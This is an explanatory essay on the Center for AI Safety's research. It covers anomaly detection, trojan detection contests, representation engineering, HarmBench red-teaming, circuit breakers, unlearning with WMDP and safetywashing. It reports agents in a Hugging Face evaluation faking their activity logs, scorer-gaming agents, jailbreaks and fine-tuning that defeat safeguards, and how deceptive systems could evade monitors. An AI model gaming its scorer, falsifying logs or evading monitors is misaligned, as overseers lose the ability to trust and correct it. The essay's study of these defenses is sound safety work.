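Hendrycks and Mazeika turned their advice into a questionnaire for researchers. It asks whether the work advances tasks that capabilities research already pursues, whether it helps with goals such as reasoning, and whether educational attainment strongly predicts the skill being studied. The answer to all three questions is yes for both MMLU and MATH, so both would fail as safety projects.

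There are two good defenses. Nobody can apply the rule without a test of general capability, and MMLU serves as that test for the Center's own WMDP benchmark. Capability tests also help people forecast what future models will be able to do, which the 2021 agenda lists among the problems that need work.

But Hendrycks and Mazeika also write that good benchmarks make research goals concrete and draw large numbers of researchers toward them. That would apply to MMLU as well as to safety benchmarks. Developers had strong commercial reasons to improve their models and would have found other targets, so MMLU probably sped up their progress only a little. The strict version of the rule would still count that as a harm. Both tests predate the rule, though Hendrycks was already doing safety research when he made them.

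According to the biography in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks spent about a week on general capabilities as an undergraduate to gain the freedom to choose his own research, and he developed GELU during that week.

### Familiar work under a new name

Some alignment researchers fear that newcomers will continue their existing research and call it safety. Critics have compared this to nanotechnology. They say academics and companies pushed aside the field's founder, Eric Drexler, and spent the new government money on ordinary materials science. Another reader of *Pragmatic AI Safety* objected that it seemed to tell machine-learning researchers they could make AI safe without really changing what they do.

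Hendrycks and Woodside explained that *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* was for academics, many of whom would not have welcomed a full discussion of existential risk, so the paper refers to "long-term and long-tail risks" instead. A student could therefore take up one of its problems without knowing its ultimate purpose, and would then have no particular reason to stay with it if a more publishable version came along.

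Hendrycks and Woodside warned that researchers who don't share the original motive may drift toward goals that no longer matter, and wrote that funders and researchers who do share it have to keep the field on course. The rule against capabilities externalities also helps, because a project that merely relabels ordinary progress as safety work will show a large gain in capability.

The rule doesn't filter out work that is harmless but useless. In 2021 most research on deliberately misleading images studied changes too small for a person to notice, although Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that a real attacker would have no reason to stick to such small changes. Those papers rarely improved general capabilities, so they satisfy the rule. Whether they also reduce catastrophic risk depends on how well the simplified problem represents the real one.

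### Speculative concerns

Many academics have the opposite complaint, that the agenda brings speculation about future disasters into a field with more pressing problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that governments routinely prepare for unlikely disasters, and that COVID-19 showed why they should. They add that researchers can study small versions of the problems in existing systems. Knowing when a medical model is overconfident, for example, is useful even to people who don't believe superintelligence is possible.

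This answer works for the research but does less to settle who belongs in the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish how researchers would define AI safety if asked from the definition they follow in practice. Most would say the field tries to prevent harm from AI, but many treat work on bias or privacy as marginal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also criticize the growing habit of treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, as Hendrycks and Mazeika do.

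In *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks and Woodside list privacy, along with an abstract topic in optimization, among the machine-learning problems outside their program. Leaving it out is reasonable for a program aimed at preventing extinction, but harder to justify in a definition of "ML safety" for a whole discipline, since an AI system can plainly cause harm by leaking medical records.

The 2021 agenda also covers present harms. It names fairness as a value that AI systems should learn, and criticizes recommendation systems that put clicks ahead of users' wellbeing. An academic who cares about such harms could find several projects in it, but no argument for putting those projects first.

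### How far the field has moved

Hendrycks and Woodside set a target for the plan. By Hendrycks's own count, about 2% of the papers at NeurIPS in 2021 concerned safety, and they wanted the share across machine learning to pass 30%. If the share doubled every two years, this fifteenfold increase would take about eight years, until 2029. The most direct way to check progress would be to repeat the count at a recent conference. The repeat would have to use the same definition of safety, since many more authors now have reasons to use the word.

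The evidence about who joined is mixed. In 2025, Harding and Kirk-Giannini described AI safety as an academic discipline with increasing support from funders and leaders who had growing influence with policymakers. They also called mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model computes its answers, an increasingly influential part of machine learning. Mechanistic interpretability belongs to transparency, which *Pragmatic AI Safety* rated as crowded and hard to make progress in, so researchers did not simply follow the Center's priorities.

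Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers worried about existential risk as having built their own intellectual world outside academia, which freed them from academia's baggage but may have deprived them of some of its strengths. Part of the reason is money. Less than a decade ago, a university laboratory could train a language model on a handful of graphics processors, but it could not afford to train today's leading models. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack came from METR and Redwood Research, neither of which is a university, and they could do the work only because OpenAI gave them access.

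## Whether robustness and anomaly detection reduce catastrophic risk

Academics were already working on robustness and anomaly detection when the Center began recruiting them, so they could start on safety without changing fields. Most of the early experiments used small images of animals, road signs and handwritten digits. Whether this work makes a catastrophe less likely depends on how well it carries over to language models and to opponents who adapt, including AI systems that may be trying to avoid detection.

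### From a misread image to a disaster

Robustness matters first because of hostile users. A developer can train a model to refuse to help with a biological weapon, but that training doesn't protect against a determined user who can get around the refusal.

Robustness also matters when AI systems grade one another. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect developers to train agents to earn high scores from models that stand in for human judgment. An agent that searches hard enough will find flaws in the scoring model and exploit them instead of doing what people want. If the flaws are hard enough to find, doing the job properly becomes the easier way to score well. Agents may well make the effort to find them, since hundreds of the agents in OpenAI's ExploitGym tests worked on fooling their scorer.

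Hendrycks and Mazeika hope anomaly detectors could warn of proxy gaming, deception, rogue agents, hidden functions in a model and attempts at misuse, and could even scan hospitals for new diseases. Ideally, a detector would notice a rogue AI system with "substantial lead time." Hendrycks and colleagues add in their 2021 agenda that people who misuse AI have a reason to try new methods, because defenders soon learn to block the familiar ones. A filter that recognizes only past attacks would miss the new ones.

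### Spotting unfamiliar inputs

The simplest anomaly detector uses numbers that an ordinary classifier already produces. A classifier gives each input one raw score per category, then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ)

Here *z*ᵢ is the raw score for category *i*. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed treating an input as suspicious if the model gives no category a high probability.

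Suppose a classifier can label photos only as cat, dog or horse, and its operator flags any photo whose highest probability is below 70%. A photo of a cat gets raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, which convert to probabilities of 94%, 5% and 2%, so it passes. A photo of a truck gets 2, 1.5 and 1, which convert to 51%, 31% and 19%, so the operator gets a warning.

The method has a weakness, because softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. A picture of static might match every category badly and score −6, −9 and −10. Those scores are as far apart as the cat picture's, so the classifier again gives "cat" a probability of 94%. Similarly, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. The method still worked fairly well there, because real digits usually got even higher confidence.

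The tests used a score called AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. A classifier trained on ten kinds of object reached 95% when the unfamiliar pictures were landscapes and other scenes. But a program that labeled parts of speech in newspaper articles reached only 61% when the unfamiliar text came from blogs, which resemble newspapers. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still called the method a hard-to-beat baseline.

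The next advance was to show the classifier some unfamiliar things during training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took a trained image classifier and trained it a little more, on its usual pictures plus a large, varied collection of unrelated ones. For the unrelated pictures they added this penalty to the usual one:

λ × (average of −log *p*ᵢ over all categories)

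The penalty is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly, an output that expresses complete uncertainty. For the static above, the average is 2.4, and an even split among three categories would lower it to 1.1. The weight λ, which was 0.5 for images, controls how much the penalty counts relative to classifying the usual pictures correctly.

They then tested the classifiers on unfamiliar images from other sources. The table gives the share of familiar images wrongly flagged when the detector was strict enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

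| Familiar images | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| 10 kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| 200 kinds of object (Tiny ImageNet) | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| 365 kinds of scene (Places365) | 63.5% | 28.2% |

After extra training on natural photographs, the house-number classifier learned to flag emojis and letters of the alphabet, kinds of anomaly it had not seen in training. Classifiers trained on artificial noise learned to flag only that noise.

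Outlier exposure fits the Center's rule against capabilities externalities well. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ, the weight on the outlier exposure loss, so that classification accuracy hardly changed. More accurate classifiers usually detect anomalies better, but here detection improved without a meaningful gain in accuracy. However, none of the anomalies in these tests was designed to look normal.

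### When the event is rare

The outlier-exposure tests had one unfamiliar example for every five familiar ones. Dangerous requests to a popular chatbot are presumably much rarer, so a larger share of alarms would be false even if the detector had the same error rates.

Suppose one request in a million is dangerous, and a monitor flags 99% of dangerous requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of a billion requests, it flags 990 of the 1,000 dangerous ones and about a million harmless ones. About one in a thousand flagged requests is therefore dangerous, compared with one in a million of all requests.

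This monitor would have an AUROC of at least 99%, which looks close to perfect. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is not ideal when one kind of input is far more common than the other, and reported a second measure that accounts for the balance. The CIFAR-10 detector in the table, after outlier exposure, would do much worse than the hypothetical monitor, raising about 100,000 false alarms for each true one if one input in a million were anomalous.

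Whether a thousand false alarms per true one is tolerable depends on how the alarms are handled. If the model declines to answer whenever an alarm is raised, it wrongly refuses one harmless request in a thousand, which a company might accept. If each alarm goes to a person who can review 500 a day, a million alarms would take 2,000 working days to find 990 dangerous requests. People who see almost nothing but false alarms also stop taking them seriously, which the 2021 agenda calls alarm fatigue.

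A second check on the flagged requests would reduce the false alarms to about 1,000 and leave about 980 true alarms, if it is as accurate as the first monitor and its mistakes are independent. But two AI monitors with similar training will probably flag the same harmless requests, so the improvement would be smaller.

### Hidden behavior

A trojan is a behavior hidden in a model by someone who wants it to appear only when the model receives a secret signal, the trigger. For example, a face-recognition system at a locked door might admit anyone who wears a particular piece of jewelry. Hendrycks and Mazeika regard trojans as a small-scale version of the "treacherous turn", since in both cases a system behaves well in every test and does harm later.

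Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues ran a contest at NeurIPS in 2022, described in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023). They trained 3,000 small image classifiers and hid trojans in half of them, designing the trojans to be hard to find. Contestants received 1,000 of the classifiers, labeled by whether they had trojans, and had to build a detector to sort the rest. Of the 193 teams that joined, 70 submitted entries.

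The best existing trojan detector reached an AUROC of 73.7%. The winners reached 99.98% by feeding simple statistics about each layer's parameters into a small prediction program. In another track, teams tried to hide trojans better, and a strong existing detector did no better than guessing on the best entries. The organizers then used one of these hiding methods to make 1,000 new classifiers. Existing detectors scored at most 60% on them, while the contestants' new detectors scored 100%.

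A trojan that evades the known detectors may still be caught by a new one. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) got strong results on many trojan detection competitions with a simple method. They used each model's parameters as inputs and fitted one weighted sum that separated clean models from trojaned ones.

But these detectors learned from examples. The other contests that Huster and colleagues used, from a US government program, each supplied between 120 and 288 labeled models. A company checking its newest model for deception doesn't have a hundred copies already known to be honest or deceptive. The contests measured how well people can recognize a known kind of tampering, which is much easier than finding an unknown kind.

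The 2023 contest moved to language models and was much harder. According to NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), teams in one track had to find trojan triggers, and teams in another had to make a model misbehave despite its safety training. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues explain in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) that the model in the first track contained 1,000 trojans, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs. Contestants knew all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to work out the triggers for the other 80.

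The organizers scored how closely each guess matched a real trigger, from 0 to 1. The top entries scored about 0.16, while random sentences of a similar kind scored about 0.14 because short texts share some words by chance. The contestants' guesses still produced the harmful outputs. In the best run that *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports, they did so almost every time, with a score of 0.987, while matching the real triggers at 0.167.

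So the model had many inputs that could set off each harmful output, and a defender who finds a working trigger cannot tell whether someone planted it. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, added a separate stage to tell planted triggers from lookalikes, and reported promising results on two sets of test models. The contest also links trojans to robustness, because deliberate tampering is hard to detect in a model that ordinary attackers can push into almost any output.

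IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, studied trojans in AI models for several years in its TrojAI program. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, found that examining a model's parameters works best on smaller models when clean reference models are available, and much less well on large ones. Working backward from a model to find the trigger was arguably the most successful approach, but it needs far more computing. Methods for images often failed on language. Nobody has found a way to remove a trojan and be certain it is gone. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a "security crisis" because the range of possible inputs is so large and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

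TrojAI also found "natural" trojans, which form when a model learns a false shortcut, such as linking cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these much like planted ones. This makes trojan research somewhat more relevant to the Center, because dangerous hidden behavior can arise without anyone planting it.

### Reading a model from the inside

A model's lie may read the same as an honest answer, so some researchers examine the model's internal activity instead. In *Representation Engineering*, a project led from the Center, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) searched for patterns in that activity associated with whole concepts, such as honesty or power. Mechanistic interpretability usually starts with individual units and connections instead. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, divides representation engineering into reading a model's internal state and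 controlling it.

To read honesty, Zou and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They gave the model pairs of prompts that were alike except that one told it to be honest and the other told it to be dishonest.
2. They recorded the model's internal activity at a chosen layer, which is a long list of numbers.
3. They subtracted one list from the other in each pair and found the direction that the differences had most in common.
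4. They scored new text by how far the model's activity pointed in that direction.

Suppose the activity consists of two numbers instead of thousands, and is (3, 1) under the honest instruction and (1, 2) under the dishonest one. The difference is (2, −1). New activity of (2, 0) scores 2 × 2 + 0 × (−1), or 4, which leans toward honesty. Activity of (0, 2) scores −2, which leans toward dishonesty.

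The scores distinguished the two instructions more than 90% of the time on examples that Zou and colleagues had held back. Adding the honest direction to the model's activity also changed its behavior. The best version raised a Llama 2 model's score on TruthfulQA, a test full of common misconceptions, from 35.9% to 54.0%, but required more than three times as much computation per answer. In a set of text-based games, Zou and colleagues trained another Llama 2 model to suppress activity linked to power-seeking and immorality. Its power score fell from 106.2 to 100.0 and its immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5, while its game reward barely changed.

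These results are encouraging, but they come from a model that was instructed to lie, which is not the case that worries the Center. The lie detector also responded when a model was only reasoning about the consequences of lying. The immorality detector responded to the words "use the gun" in a harmless passage, and Zou and colleagues acknowledged that it may not reliably track intent. High detection accuracy also doesn't show that a direction drives a model's behavior. When Zou and colleagues compared ways of finding the direction for a different concept, the most accurate method found one that was correlated with the concept but had little or no effect on what the model did.

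Zou and colleagues also made an honest model lie by subtracting the honest direction, so whoever controls a model's internals can use the same method to make it less trustworthy.

### Testing refusals

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. By 2024 many research groups had automated this for language models, but nobody could tell whose attacks or defenses were best. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine ways of testing them. One neglected setting, the maximum length of the model's answer, could change an attack's success rate by up to 30%.

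HarmBench is the Center's attempt at a common test. It has 510 harmful behaviors, 400 with only text and 110 with an image, ranging from cybercrime and chemical weapons to harassment and copyright violation. An automated attack tries to elicit each one, a classifier judges whether the model complied, and the attack's score is the share of attempts that worked. Developers may tune their methods on 100 behaviors but not on the other 410. The test includes 100 requests that come with specific background material, because a general request often yields nothing that a search engine couldn't provide. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) stresses these contextual requests, since putting a harmful request in a realistic setting makes attacks much more likely to succeed.

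Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defenses. No attack succeeded against every model, and no defense stopped every attack. Robustness did not depend on a model's size, which matters for the Center's strategy because it suggests that building bigger models will not by itself make them robust. The paper's own defense, which ran a strong automated attack throughout training and taught the model to resist it, withstood that attack better than earlier defenses did.

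### Circuit breakers

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down a request, and an attacker's job is to disguise the request. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) takes a different approach and interferes with the harmful answer itself. The training has two parts. When the text is harmful, the training program penalizes the model if its internal activity still points the same way as the original model's:

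penalty = max(0, cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between the two patterns of activity. If they point in nearly the same direction, the cosine, and therefore the penalty, might be 0.9. If they are at a right angle, the penalty is zero. When the text is harmless, the program penalizes any change from the original activity, to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. If a user gets past the model's refusal, its answer should then become incoherent partway through.

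In the paper's tests, one automated attack succeeded against Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model 44.5% of the time before circuit-breaker training and 2.5% after. An operator could also watch the model's internal activity for signs that a breaker has tripped, then stop the answer and explain why.

Robustness forces an attacker to make many attempts, which gives a monitor more chances to detect the attack. It took 20,000 attempts to jailbreak one of these models in a prize competition. If one person had made all of them, the imaginary monitor from the earlier example would have raised about 19,800 alarms, compared with about 20 for an innocent customer who sent 20,000 harmless requests. The company could easily tell the two apart by counting alarms per account, even though any single alarm is probably false.

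That advantage disappears if the attacker has a private copy of the model. Schwinn (2024) tested models with circuit breakers in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, using an attack that works on the numbers inside the model and so requires direct access to it. A few simple changes to the attack raised its success rate to 100%. Schwinn noted that the result might not carry over to attackers who can only type text, but also that researchers have published overconfident claims about new defenses since the early work on images. The competition figure is best read as evidence about a model that attackers can reach only through a company's servers.

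### Safeguards on models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer has published. Users can fine-tune it, meaning train it further on data they choose, and a short round of fine-tuning can undo a safeguard. The Center for AI Safety sees a benefit in such models because they keep power from concentrating in a few companies. In 2024 it announced a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards, which are intended to survive deliberate attempts to remove them by fine-tuning.

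One way to build such a safeguard is to simulate the attack during training. The training program copies the model, fine-tunes the copy to remove the safeguard, measures how quickly that works, and adjusts the original so that removing the safeguard would take longer. It repeats this with many kinds of fine-tuning.

The developer has to choose in advance which attacks to rehearse, while an attacker can choose a method afterward and has no deadline. A company that finds a flaw in a hosted model can fix it the same day, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The Center wrote in its announcement that open-weight models would become much more viable *if* researchers could robustly remove hazardous knowledge. Given how circuit breakers fared against an attacker with full access, a claim of tamper resistance should probably count for little until outsiders have spent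 a long time trying to break the safeguard.

Filtering the training data is an alternative, since nobody can talk a model into revealing what it never learned. The rarity of dangerous material is also less of a problem for filtering. Suppose a developer has 10 billion documents, 100,000 of them dangerous, and a filter as accurate as the imaginary monitor. The filter wrongly discards about 10 million harmless documents, but that is only 0.1% of the collection, and nobody has to review them. About 1,000 dangerous documents slip through. An agent that can search the web could still look up what the filter removed. Filtering for dangerous topics would also not catch data planted to create a trojan, because such data may look harmless. Reese and colleagues add that no single organization can realistically check all the public data and ready-made models that developers rely on.

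### What monitors caught and missed

The two largest recent cases suggest that a lack of better algorithms causes fewer detector failures than the research might imply. In the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code, Anthropic noticed the attackers only after their innocent-looking requests had got past the model's refusals. A monitor that judges one request at a time would have little basis for flagging any of them, because the evidence was in the pattern across requests.

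In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was not running its monitors, and staff who followed up an alert in June let the evaluation continue. Better anomaly detection would not have changed that decision, though a clearer explanation of what the agents were doing might have. The 2021 agenda called for detectors that trace an anomaly's source and separate nuisances from hazards, and this work now looks more urgent than raising AUROC by another point.

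The agents also faked entries in their activity logs. Hendrycks and Mazeika had compared future AI systems to Volkswagen's diesel engines, which cut their emissions only during tests. A detector that reads logs works only if the logs are accurate, so its designer has to consider what the monitored system can alter.

### How much this helps against a capable system

Few people would dispute that robustness and anomaly detection help against misuse. An attacker who needs thousands of attempts, or skills that most people lack, may give up or get caught. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue on these grounds that making attacks harder is worthwhile even if no defense is perfect.

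It is less clear whether the methods would work on a capable system that hides its aims. Anomaly detectors look for unusual behavior, and such a system would try to look normal. Its first unusual act might be the harmful one, which would leave none of the lead time that Hendrycks and Mazeika want. Contestants in the trojan challenges had labeled examples or knew the harmful outputs, yet the 2023 contestants did little better than chance at finding the planted triggers. Neither kind of help would be available for a new model that had developed an aim of its own.

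These methods are still worth pursuing for two reasons. First, the systems that have misbehaved so far did not hide it perfectly. The Hugging Face agents wrote down much of what they were doing, where a monitor could have read it. Second, a deceptive system has to keep up its deception on every input, while its developer can test millions of copies and look inside them. Reading internal activity seems the most promising of these methods for detecting deception because it does not rely on the system's own account of itself, but the evidence so far comes mostly from models that were told to lie. Robust scoring models may matter more than any detector because they would make training less likely to reward deception.

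### Whether companies would do it anyway

A nonprofit adds little by working on these problems if companies would solve them anyway for commercial reasons. Companies do have some commercial reason to work on them, because a chatbot that helps criminals is bad for business, and leading developers already used red teaming, filters and refusal training when HarmBench came out. But companies have less reason to prepare for events that have never happened, as Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2021, and the harm from the worst ones would fall mostly on other people.

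The safeguards around ChatGPT could have greatly reduced attacks like those in the Hugging Face case, but OpenAI had left many safeguards off in an internal test that no customer would see. Commercial pressure encourages companies to make their products safe, but a catastrophe could also start before there is a product.

Companies also have little reason to publish a test that might rank their model below a competitor's. Before HarmBench, nobody could compare defenses across papers, and the developers had not fixed that. The argument that the market would not have supplied the Center's work is therefore stronger for its shared tests than for any particular defense, which a company could copy, improve or replace within a year.

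## Benchmarks as a way to steer research

The Center for AI Safety builds shared tests partly to influence what other people work on. In the Center's *Devising ML Metrics*, Hendrycks and Woodside argue that metrics drive machine learning, so anyone who wants to start a subfield has to define a score that improves as the problem gets solved. WMDP, the Center's test of hazardous knowledge, gives researchers the task of cutting a model's score from, say, 64% to the 25% it would get by guessing, without damaging its other abilities.

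Most benchmarks are never widely used. Hendrycks and Woodside think a benchmark's strengths multiply together, so one serious weakness can ruin it. Researchers avoid tests that are awkward to run, need human judges or report a dozen numbers instead of one. They also prefer tests on which current models do badly, because a score of 90% leaves a new method little room to improve.

A benchmark also needs enough questions. If a model gets about half of 100 questions right, its score has a standard error of five percentage points, which would hide a one-point improvement. With 3,668 questions the error falls to about 0.8 points.

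Hendrycks and Woodside advise against updating a benchmark often, because people need to compare scores over time. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) argues the opposite, citing transport, aerospace and drug testing, where engineers repeatedly refine their measures. A fixed test is better for a competition, but it becomes a worse guide to danger as models and attackers change.

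### Turning a worry about weapons into questions

AI developers were already testing their models for dangerous abilities when *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public test. The developers' tests were private and covered only a few scenarios, so outside researchers could not use them to develop defenses. The Center, Scale AI and a group of academics and consultants spent more than $200,000 on the public test, or about $55 a question.

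A public list of dangerous facts would help attackers, so the experts wrote questions about closely related knowledge instead. They worked out the steps an attacker would take, then asked about precursors, related topics and components. In biology, for example, they included general techniques for reconstructing viruses but no instructions for making a particular weapon. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question. Two more experts judged whether each biology and chemistry question was too sensitive to publish, and lawyers reviewed the set against export controls. The Center for AI Safety's launch announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, reported 4,157 questions, and the revised set has 3,668.

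According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan. The benchmark is therefore more reliable for ruling out this danger than for confirming it.

### Removing the knowledge

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. Li and colleagues published a method with the test, called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text and preserves it on harmless text, by minimizing this penalty:

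penalty = ‖*h*′(hazardous) − *c*·*u*‖² + α × ‖*h*′(harmless) − *h*(harmless)‖²

Here *h* is the original model's activity at one layer, and *h*′ is the activity at the same layer in the model being trained. The random direction *u* stays fixed, *c* sets how far training pushes the activity in that direction, and α sets how strongly training protects harmless knowledge.

Suppose the activity consists of two numbers and *c*·*u* is (6, 8). A hazardous passage produces (2, 1), so the first term is 4² + 7², or 65. Training pushes the activity toward (6, 8), a strong signal that carries no useful information for the later layers. If a harmless passage used to produce (1, 3) and now produces (1.5, 3), the second term is 0.25 times α. With a large α, even that small change adds a lot to the loss.

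The hazardous text came from biology papers and from software documents on GitHub, and the harmless text came from Wikipedia. The table shows accuracy before and after RMU.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi 34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

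Three earlier unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr. The one that removed the most biology knowledge left accuracy on the biology questions at 43.8% and lowered the MMLU score by seven points.

RMU lowered overall accuracy on MMLU only slightly, but it greatly reduced accuracy on introductory virology and computer security, which doctors and defenders need. Li and colleagues suggest giving approved professionals the original model and everyone else the treated one. They did not apply RMU to chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the drawbacks.

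Li and colleagues also checked whether the knowledge was gone. They had removed 122 especially sensitive biology questions before publishing, and the model's accuracy on these fell about as much as it did on the public ones. This is good evidence that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for the sensitive ones. Their test against attackers was much more limited, covering just two questions. An automated attack got the answers out of the original Yi model within 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the treated model after 2,500.

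RMU changed only three layers, and Li and colleagues acknowledged that it might obscure knowledge more than remove it. Later work supports this. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich and Princeton recovered most of the hazardous ability by fine-tuning RMU-treated models on ten unrelated examples, and they also succeeded with carefully adapted jailbreaks. The jailbreaks matter for both open-weight and hosted models, but the fine-tuning result matters mainly for open-weight ones, since a company that hosts its model can apply unlearning after a customer's fine-tuning.

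WMDP succeeded in steering research. It gave researchers a common target, which they used to show that the method published with it was weak. Its influence on decisions about real models is less clear. The Center for AI Safety's 2024 review mentions government use of HarmBench but none of WMDP. xAI included WMDP in its 2025 risk management framework, but Hendrycks advises xAI, so this is weak evidence of independent demand. The Virology Capabilities Test comes closer than WMDP to measuring the practical help a would-be attacker needs.

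### Extracting a capability score

A benchmark can steer researchers in the wrong direction if they can raise their scores simply by building stronger models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often this happens. Most of the team worked at the Center, and Hendrycks supplied the idea. They proceeded as follows:

1. They ran 26 open-weight chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including MMLU and MATH, and rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
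2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 results on which the models differed most. Each model's value on that sum was its capability score.
3. They ran the models on a safety test, scored so that higher meant safer.
4. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the two scores, which compares rankings. It is 100% if the models come in the same order on both and −100% if the order reverses.

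The single capability score captured 71% of the variation across the 12 tests, so one number describes these models' general ability fairly well.

In an invented example, five models take two capability tests and three safety tests.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capability score | Truthfulness | Attacks resisted | Hazardous questions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | −1.0 | 35 | 70 | 65 |
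| B | 50 | 10 | −1.5 | 30 | 55 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 20 | −0.5 | 50 | 80 | 55 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 1.0 | 45 | 50 | 40 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 2.0 | 60 | 60 | 30 |

Both capability tests have a standard deviation of about 14.1. Model A is 20 points below average on knowledge, which rescales to −1.41, and exactly average on mathematics, which rescales to 0. The analysis always weights two positively correlated tests equally, at 1/√2 each, so A's capability score is −1.41/√2, or −1.0. With 12 tests, a computer has to find the weights.

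For five models without ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − Σ*d*²/20, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The models rank the same on truthfulness as on capability, except that C and D swap places. Those two each have a *d* of 1, so the correlation is 1 − 2/20, or 90%. The correlation with capability is −10% for attacks resisted and −100% for hazardous questions missed.

If the developer of E trained a larger version that scored 66 on truthfulness and advertised it as safer, that would be safetywashing, even if the developer didn't mean to mislead anyone.

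### Which tests track capability

The table gives a selection of the actual correlations.

| Test | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% |
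| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attacks | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI, power score | Avoiding power in text games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. They treat correlations below 40% as low. About half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated strongly with capability.

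Similar-sounding tests often gave different results. Scores for resisting older attacks on language models, such as misleading sentences, correlated with capability, while scores for resisting jailbreaks did not. For calibration, the difference came from the scoring rule. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that only compares stated confidence with actual success. Ren and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell from a verbal argument which tests are distinct from capability, and that anyone publishing a safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability.

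Ren and colleagues give BBQ, a test of social bias, as an example of the problem. For comparison, it includes a set of questions in which the context reveals the right answer. Accuracy on these questions has a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety metric. Ren and colleagues blame the problem partly on public relations, grant applications and the habit of counting anything a safety team publishes as safety work.

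### Limits of the method

A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, as Ren and colleagues note. A test that scored models by coin flips would also have a correlation near zero.

The sample is also small. With only 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 1% to 68%. Eight of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 family, so the sample contains less independent information than its size suggests. These limits don't cast doubt on the large correlations, but they make the distinction between "low" and "moderate" ones unreliable.

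All the models date from 2023 and 2024, and the main analysis leaves out closed models such as GPT-4o. Correlations can change if developers find a safeguard that works better on larger models, or if they start training against a particular test. Ren and colleagues advise rechecking the correlations as training methods change.

Another objection is that researchers can use a test for more than measuring a model's accuracy. GPQA's creators wanted questions hard enough to study how people supervise a model that knows more than they do. Such experiments measure how often the supervisors reach the truth, which depends only partly on the model's own accuracy. The 77.7% correlation between accuracy and general capabilities therefore does not show that supervision improves automatically as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues reply that, in practice, researchers have mostly used this line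 of work to make models answer questions better. They also doubt that rules about proper use will hold, because a popular score creates pressure to raise it by any means.

They advise leaving problems that lessen as models become more capable to the companies, and working on whatever will persist. This makes sense when models eventually improve enough to solve the problem. But a model can rank first on a truthfulness test and still be too unreliable for some tasks, and a correlation between rankings cannot show whether the best model is safe. A better argument for the advice is the Center's older point that companies will pay for these improvements anyway.

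### From a score to a risk

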